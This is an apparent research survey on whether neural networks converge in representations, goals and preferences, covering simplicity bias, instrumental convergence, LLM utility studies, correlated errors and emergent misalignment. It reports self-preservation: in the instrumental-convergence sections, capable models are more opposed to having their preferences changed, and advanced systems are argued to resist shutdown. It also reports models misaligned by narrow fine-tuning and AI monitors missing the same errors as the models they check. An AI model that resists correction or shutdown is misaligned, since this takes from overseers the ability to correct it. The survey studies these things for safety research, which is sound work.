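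The simplicity-bias hypothesis is circular if "simple" means whatever networks tend to learn. Even with an independent definition, there are so many measures of simplicity that one will probably fit any result. Researchers can make the hypothesis easier to refute by choosing a measure first and using it to predict which solution networks will learn. This version also predicts that networks with different biases will learn different solutions. The claim that the bias grows with network size is the easiest to refute, and the measurements on untrained networks already count against it.

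The broader claim that representations converge has the same difficulty. Yao and colleagues argue that a claim about representations must specify what object it concerns, how to extract that object, what property it has, and which transformations leave it the same. Any two networks that distinguish all the inputs share a representation if every invertible map counts as preserving it, but probably no two real networks do if only exact rotations count. Huh and colleagues' hypothesis can be tested by choosing a set of allowed transformations between these extremes, but the result may depend on the choice. Gröger and colleagues add that similarity scores have no natural scale, so even with a corrected score, one can't tell how much similarity amounts to convergence.

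*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a network responds the same way to cows and grassy fields because cows in its training pictures usually stand on grass. We can't tell from its activity alone whether it represents cows, grass or "cows or grass". Two networks' representations could match closely because both networks learned the same accidental association. Testing them on pictures of cows indoors and of empty fields would help show whether they share a model of reality or just the same correlations.

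### Why public models cannot separate the causes

Surveys of public models can't replace this design, however many models they include, because some of the cells are nearly empty. Developers rarely train a very large model on a narrow task, or a small one on everything they have. Size and data also rise together. If two factors have a correlation of *r* across models, the variance of each estimated effect grows by a factor of

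$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

When model size and training data have a correlation of 0.95, the variance of the estimated effect of size is about 10 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. A hundred models then provide about as much information about the effect of size as ten would without that correlation. Related models from one developer provide even less.

Developers also usually release only one seed of each model, so a survey can't compare the differences between models with those due to chance. Public models also don't come with a measured simplicity bias. Later training adds another difference between models. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, the mismatches between representation and reasoning were stronger in base models than in models further trained to follow instructions.

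### What separation would cost

Huang and colleagues estimate that they used about 68,000 GPU-hours, or 20 per network. This assumes each network used its full allocation of five GPUs for four hours, so they may have used less. At the same rate, the twelve-cell design with 20 seeds would need 240 networks and 4,800 GPU-hours. Adding the control group and the second stopping rule would perhaps double that.

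The design is also feasible for small language models. A standard estimate is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Training a billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens therefore takes $1.2\times10^{20}$ operations, or about 83 hours on a GPU that sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second. Training 240 such models would take about 20,000 GPU-hours, less than a third of Huang and colleagues' total.

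The full design is too expensive to run on frontier models. Assuming for illustration that one training run costs $500 million, the 120 large networks would cost $60 billion. Even training two seeds in each of the six large cells would cost $6 billion, and it would give only one pair to compare per cell. A developer could instead train a second seed of one frontier model for $500 million. Comparing the two models would show how similar their representations are, but not which of the three causes made them similar.

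A more practical approach is to run the full design at several smaller model sizes and check whether each effect grows, shrinks or stays the same. Extrapolating to frontier models would still be uncertain, because a cause that matters little in a billion-parameter model could matter more in a much larger one.

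## Whether the same pressures shape goals and policies

The three hypotheses concern how networks represent the world. An agent also needs a policy for choosing actions, and the policy may serve a goal. If the same pressures acted on goals, independently built AI systems would tend to share goals as well as representations of the world.

### One map and two opposite goals

An agent moves through a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. At each step it moves one cell left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. Agent A earns a point for every step that ends in cell 5, and agent B earns a point for every step that ends in cell 1. Both need the same world model, which lists where each move leads from each cell. But A's best policy is to always move right, and B's is to always move left.

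Measures of representational similarity can miss this difference completely. Suppose each agent represents a cell by two numbers, its position relative to the middle and how good it is for that agent.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | (−2, −2) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Agent B | (−2, 2) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (2, −2) |

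The inner product of any two cells is the same for both agents (for cells 1 and 2, it is 4 in each row), so the kernels are identical and CKA is 1. A linear stitching map can translate one representation into the other by flipping the sign of the second number. Two agents can therefore share a concept of what is good for A while one seeks it and the other avoids it.

### What each pressure does to a goal

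**Task generality** favours a shared map more than a shared goal. Suppose an agent has to reach whichever cell in a corridor an instruction names. It needs to know the whole corridor, and it can follow every instruction by moving towards the named cell. The goal is an input, as it is in the world-model theorems, where the experimenter supplies the goals. Two agents trained this way could share both the map and the rule for following instructions, and still act differently when given no instruction.

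Training on more tasks can narrow down an agent's goal if the tasks reward the same thing in different environments. Suppose a lamp always stands in cell 5 while agent A trains. "Move right" and "go to the lamp" then earn the same points, so A could learn either. Rewarding A for reaching the lamp in corridors where the lamp is in other places would rule out "move right". Varying the goal within one environment narrows down only the agent's map.

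Greater capacity brings an agent closer to the best policy for its own reward, so it makes two agents' policies more alike only if their training objectives already agree. It can push the policies apart when the objectives conflict. Suppose agents A and B can each move in two directions, and their rewards favor opposite ones. Each moves in its best direction with probability *p*, independently of the other. From the same cell, they make the same move with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 50% when both move at random, 37.5% when *p* is 0.75 and zero when both are perfect. For two agents with the same reward, the corresponding figures are 50%, 62.5% and 100%.

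Simplicity bias may have more influence on how widely a disposition applies than on which disposition an agent acquires. It can favour "always go right" over "go right on weekdays and left at weekends", but not over "always go left", which is equally simple.

### The case against convergence

In the 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He allowed some exceptions, such as goals too complex for a simple mind to hold. The corridor is a simple example of the thesis, since B is exactly as competent as A.

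The thesis implies that competent systems need not share goals. An agent that knows the facts about the corridor can work out how to reach each end, but those facts don't determine which end it prefers. However, the thesis is about which combinations of competence and goals are possible, not which are likely. Training could produce similar goals in nearly every system even if other goals were possible, just as ordinary training found one solution to Qian and Pehlevan's memory task when others existed.

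Another objection is that agents that behave alike may not share goals, because very different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell raised this problem in a 2000 paper on inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good.

Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had described a less trivial case in 1999. Let $R(s,s')$ be the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its potential, and let $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, be the factor by which rewards count less with each step of delay. The new reward

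$$R'(s,s')=R(s,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

has exactly the same best policies as the old one.

In the corridor, let the potential be the cell's number and let $\gamma$ be 0.9. Moving right from cell 3 now adds 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6 to the reward, and moving left adds 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2. Later steps offset this advantage of going right, because staying in cell 5 adds −0.5 per step, while staying in cell 1 adds only −0.1. With later steps discounted, the additions total −3 whether the agent goes right for ever or left for ever. Agent B should therefore still always go left, although each step to the left now gives it a lower immediate reward.

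In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what expert demonstrations, comparisons between sequences of actions and other kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward. Often several rewards fit even unlimited data equally well. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because shaped rewards make the same actions optimal. The ambiguity in the lamp example is more serious, because an agent that goes right and one that goes to the lamp behave identically only until somebody moves the lamp.

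### The case for convergence

Agents with different final goals may still pursue the same intermediate goals. An agent can rarely achieve its goal if someone switches it off, and more resources help with most goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals, unless their designers prevented it. Nick Bostrom later developed the argument under the name instrumental convergence.

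Suppose A and B have batteries that run down, and the only charger is in cell 3. When their batteries are low, both agents should go to cell 3, so they make the same move from any other cell. Their final goals are still opposite, and if only one can charge at a time, they compete because both need the charger. This argument requires agents that plan ahead, since an agent that considers only the outcome of its next step has no reason to recharge. Similarly, Richens and colleagues found that an agent concerned only with immediate outcomes needs no world model.

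Similar training could make models' final goals more alike. Language models first learn to predict text, most of it written by people. In post-training, developers train them on examples of good answers and on ratings of their responses. Most developers want a helpful assistant that avoids causing harm, so they train their models toward similar goals. This convergence would depend on human choices, and a developer with different aims could train a model to have different goals.

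Simplicity bias could add to the effect by favoring one general disposition over many narrow rules. If "be helpful" is easier to learn than a separate rule for each kind of request, two models trained on different requests could end up with the same disposition.

### Preferences that grow more alike with scale

The best-known evidence for shared values comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They repeatedly asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then fitted a utility, or score, to each outcome, with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ that allows for inconsistent answers. In this model,

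$$P(x\text{ over }y)=F(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

Here *F* is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the language model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the more capable two models were, the more similar their utilities tended to be. They call this utility convergence and compare it with the convergence of representations, suggesting that models may grow alike in how they evaluate the world as well as in how they describe it. They suspect that overlapping pre-training data is a major cause, but they did not test this by varying the data.

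Part of the trend could come from better measurement. Weaker models chose less consistently, and noise in their answers would hide any values they had in common. Suppose every model's measured utilities consist of a shared part with variance 1 and independent noise with variance *v*. The correlation between two models is then 1/(1 + *v*), which rises from 0.50 to 0.91 as *v* falls from 1 to 0.1, even though the underlying values stay the same. Weaker models may also misunderstand some outcomes, such as a nuclear war, and so fail to rank them according to their values.

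In another experiment from the same paper, Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizen assembly, and the change carried over to new scenarios. Capable models can therefore hold different preferences from those they usually acquire, which is evidence against the idea that competence determines these values.

The same data give mixed support for instrumental convergence. More capable models were more opposed to having their preferences changed, as Omohundro would predict. But they were more opposed to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, and models' moderate preference for other kinds of power showed no trend with capability.

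### Whether these preferences are stable

Comparing the values of two models requires each to have fairly stable values. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the values of five models stayed stable across contexts, using 50 outcomes. The models chose between outcomes either in answer to a plain question or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings were very similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

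The implied trade-offs were much less stable. For a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other differed by a factor of 2.47 between contexts. The trade-offs varied most when they involved animal welfare, human life or the model's own preservation. Trhlik and colleagues leave open the possibility that a model writing a Reddit post is predicting what the poster would choose. Even so, a difference between two developers' models means little if the same model varies as much between writing tasks.

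Random noise around a single ranking does not fully explain the inconsistencies. If it did, a model that chose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports significant violations of this rule for every model and dataset tested. A model may therefore have several rankings, and two models could share some of them and not others.

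Answers can also change over time. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer to a moral dilemma 30% of the time, then 14% nine days later with the same prompt. Changes in how OpenAI ran the model might explain the drop. A survey that tested each developer's model only once could mistake such a shift for a difference in values between models.

### From stated preferences to actions

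Most of these studies asked models which outcome they would prefer, but their answers had no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead asked 20 models from ten providers to choose a task and then start working on it. Some choices were between questions from ten categories, and others were between professional tasks from nine industries.

The models ranked question categories similarly, with a median correlation of about 0.79 between pairs of models. Almost all preferred explaining concepts to giving ethical judgments. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear, a preference that developers presumably did not intend. For professional tasks, the correlation was only about 0.5 to 0.6, and several pairs of models showed no agreement or slightly opposite preferences.

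Wang and colleagues built one category of questions from what models wrote when free to write anything. Nearly every model ranked that category first, which probably raised the agreement on questions. They also had no access to models that had completed pre-training but not post-training, so they couldn't tell which stage produced the preferences.

Similarity fell further when the models had more freedom to act. Given free time to write, they produced much the same kind of essay, and another model labelled 84% of the essays "contemplative". When they had a web browser and a command line, they chose different activities, such as reading astronomy news (GPT 5.4) and drawing mathematical patterns (Opus 4.6). Wang and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Huang, Qin and others, *Knowing But Not Doing*, which found that models agreed almost perfectly in the values they stated but often departed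 from those values in their behaviour.

A stated preference may not motivate a model at all. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, measured the preferences of seven models and found them coherent, with the fitted utilities predicting 94.4% of new choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate text, for a competition. In one version of the prompt, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked highly if its entry won. In the other, the sponsor would fund an outcome it had ranked low.

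Judges who didn't know which version was which compared the resulting work:

| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against ordinary prompt | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models could do better or worse work, but their own preferences had no detectable effect on its quality. They did worse work, however, when success would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman chose those harmful outcomes because post-training had probably taught models to oppose them. Some values may therefore affect behaviour even though most rankings of outcomes do not. The models may also have doubted that any sponsor existed, but that doesn't explain why harmful outcomes had an effect.

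These results fit the distinction between representing what is good and acting on it. Mazeika and colleagues found that the most capable models named their highest-ranked outcome in over 60% of open-ended questions, so the rankings predict more than just forced choices. But naming a favourite outcome is different from working harder to bring it about. The split resembles the one in *Convergence Without Understanding* between encoding a question and producing an answer.

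### Shared mistakes and shared sources

Models could agree on correct answers simply because they are all learning about the same world, but their agreement on wrong answers needs another explanation. Shared training sources are an obvious candidate.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions and looked at the questions that both models got wrong.

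| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33.3% |

Models on the HuggingFace leaderboard agreed more on their errors when they shared a developer (by 6.6 percentage points) or a base architecture (by 7.6 points). More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these shared features. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

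Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy and uses the probability a model gives to each option. They call it CAPA:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models agree if each picks an option according to its own probabilities, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models that are right as often as these two and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For example, if two models each assign the right option a probability of 70% on average and every question has four options, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.64 then gives a CAPA score of 0.25.

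Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate models had higher similarity scores. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that similar post-training contributes to it. Changing the architecture did not seem to be enough to restore diversity.

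Errors in the benchmarks could produce some of this trend. Suppose 3 questions in every 100 have the wrong answer marked as correct, and all the models give the true answer to those. Two weaker models also both get 40 other questions wrong, and by chance give the same wrong answer to a third of them. They agree on about 16 of their 43 shared "errors", or 38%. Two stronger models both get only 3 other questions wrong and agree on one, so they agree on 4 of 6, or 67%. The measured agreement is higher for the stronger models, even though both pairs agree on a third of their real mistakes.

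Models can share errors without sharing goals. Two models can repeat the same misconception about history and still respond differently to a request for help with fraud. But the error studies provide evidence that models from different companies have many similarities that accuracy alone doesn't explain, and shared values could come from the same sources. The direct test would be to train models on separate bodies of human writing, with separate teams of raters, and see whether their preferences still converged. If their preferences instead varied with the writing and raters, that would suggest that agreement among existing models reflects what they copied rather than what competent agents must value.

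### A general disposition from narrow training

Fine-tuning is a more controlled way to test what a model learns when several dispositions fit its training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Others produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports.

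In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, also from 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the activations of such models. For each model, they found a direction in activation space by subtracting its average activations during ordinary answers from its average during misaligned ones. The directions from models trained on different topics were very similar, and removing one model's direction from another reduced the other model's misaligned answers. Different kinds of narrow training had apparently led to one general disposition.

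Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the parts of the network responsible for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model separately on medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads, the units that move information between words, by how far each pushed the activations towards misalignment. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three versions. Random top fives would share about 0.001 heads on average, though some heads may matter in almost any fine-tuning.

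Replacing each version's top five heads with those of the original model reduced misaligned answers:

| Fine-tuning topic | Before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads therefore help to cause the behaviour, although the test used only nine prompts. The three versions also started from the same trained model, so they inherited the same concepts, including any concept of harmful advice it had. Agreement between them is much weaker evidence for convergence than agreement between models that different developers trained from scratch would be.

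In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that even with the same starting model, directions were similar only when the training data had similar formats. In one model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. In another model, rewriting the medical advice as code lowered the similarity between its direction and the original one to 0.46. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made its misaligned answers more common.

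Li and colleagues argue that the harmful behaviour spreads mainly to prompts that the original model represents as similar to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer averaged −0.73. If they are right, the behaviour extends beyond the training topic but is far from universal.

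Other tests also give reason not to treat emergent misalignment as one fixed trait. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it and seemed to remove it with only 40 examples of good advice, after which more bad advice had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the team matched their lengths, bad advice could misalign the model again. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently.

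### Why the general solution wins

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn "give bad advice" or "give bad advice about medicine". Both rules fit the training data, but the narrower one needs an extra condition. In a 2026 paper, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why models learn the general rule. They could produce a model with the narrow rule by penalising changes to its behaviour on other topics. The general solution reached a low loss with a smaller change to the model, and it was more stable when they disturbed it.

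Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also searched for a narrow solution, but by varying the learning-rate schedule of a model trained on risky financial advice. No run fitted the data at least as well as another while causing clearly less misalignment elsewhere. The search covered only one model and one dataset, and all the runs may have ended near the same solution.

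These results are the best evidence that simplicity bias affects dispositions as well as representations. The bias determines how widely the disposition applies, while the training data determine whether it is harmful or helpful. How simple a generalisation is depends on the starting model. "Give bad advice" is a small change only for a network that already has a concept of bad advice, which it probably acquired from human writing. A different generalisation might be easiest for networks with different pre-training.

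### What follows for safety

The retraining and fine-tuning experiments are evidence against the idea that competence makes goals converge. If it did, the safety of advanced systems would depend largely on whether the common goal was good, and developers could do little to change it. But developers can change a capable model's preferences, for better or worse, so they can't rely on capability to produce good ones.

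If networks converge in their world models but not in their goals or policies, tools for interpreting one system's representations may work on others. The same tools could show that two systems both represent human welfare, but not that both promote it. Researchers would have to test what each system does when human welfare is relevant to its choices, including in situations unlike those in its training.

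Instrumental convergence implies that systems with quite different final goals could all resist shutdown or compete for computing power. Variety in final goals therefore offers little protection, and all of these systems would need the same safeguards. It also implies that a system's efforts to protect itself are little evidence of its final goal.

Shared training sources may also make one model more likely to miss another's mistakes. Suppose two AI monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, 1% of dangerous actions get past both monitors. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do. Goel and colleagues used nine models to judge the answers of 39 others. Judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84, and the effect remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Choosing a monitor from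 another company may therefore not be enough, and developers should measure how much its errors overlap with those of the model it monitors.

If training favours general dispositions, a small amount of harmful data can affect behaviour far beyond its topic. Training on good conduct in a few areas might also spread, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that it would spread least to situations the model represents as very different from those areas. Developers would need to test those situations directly and check for several kinds of misbehaviour instead of relying on a single score.
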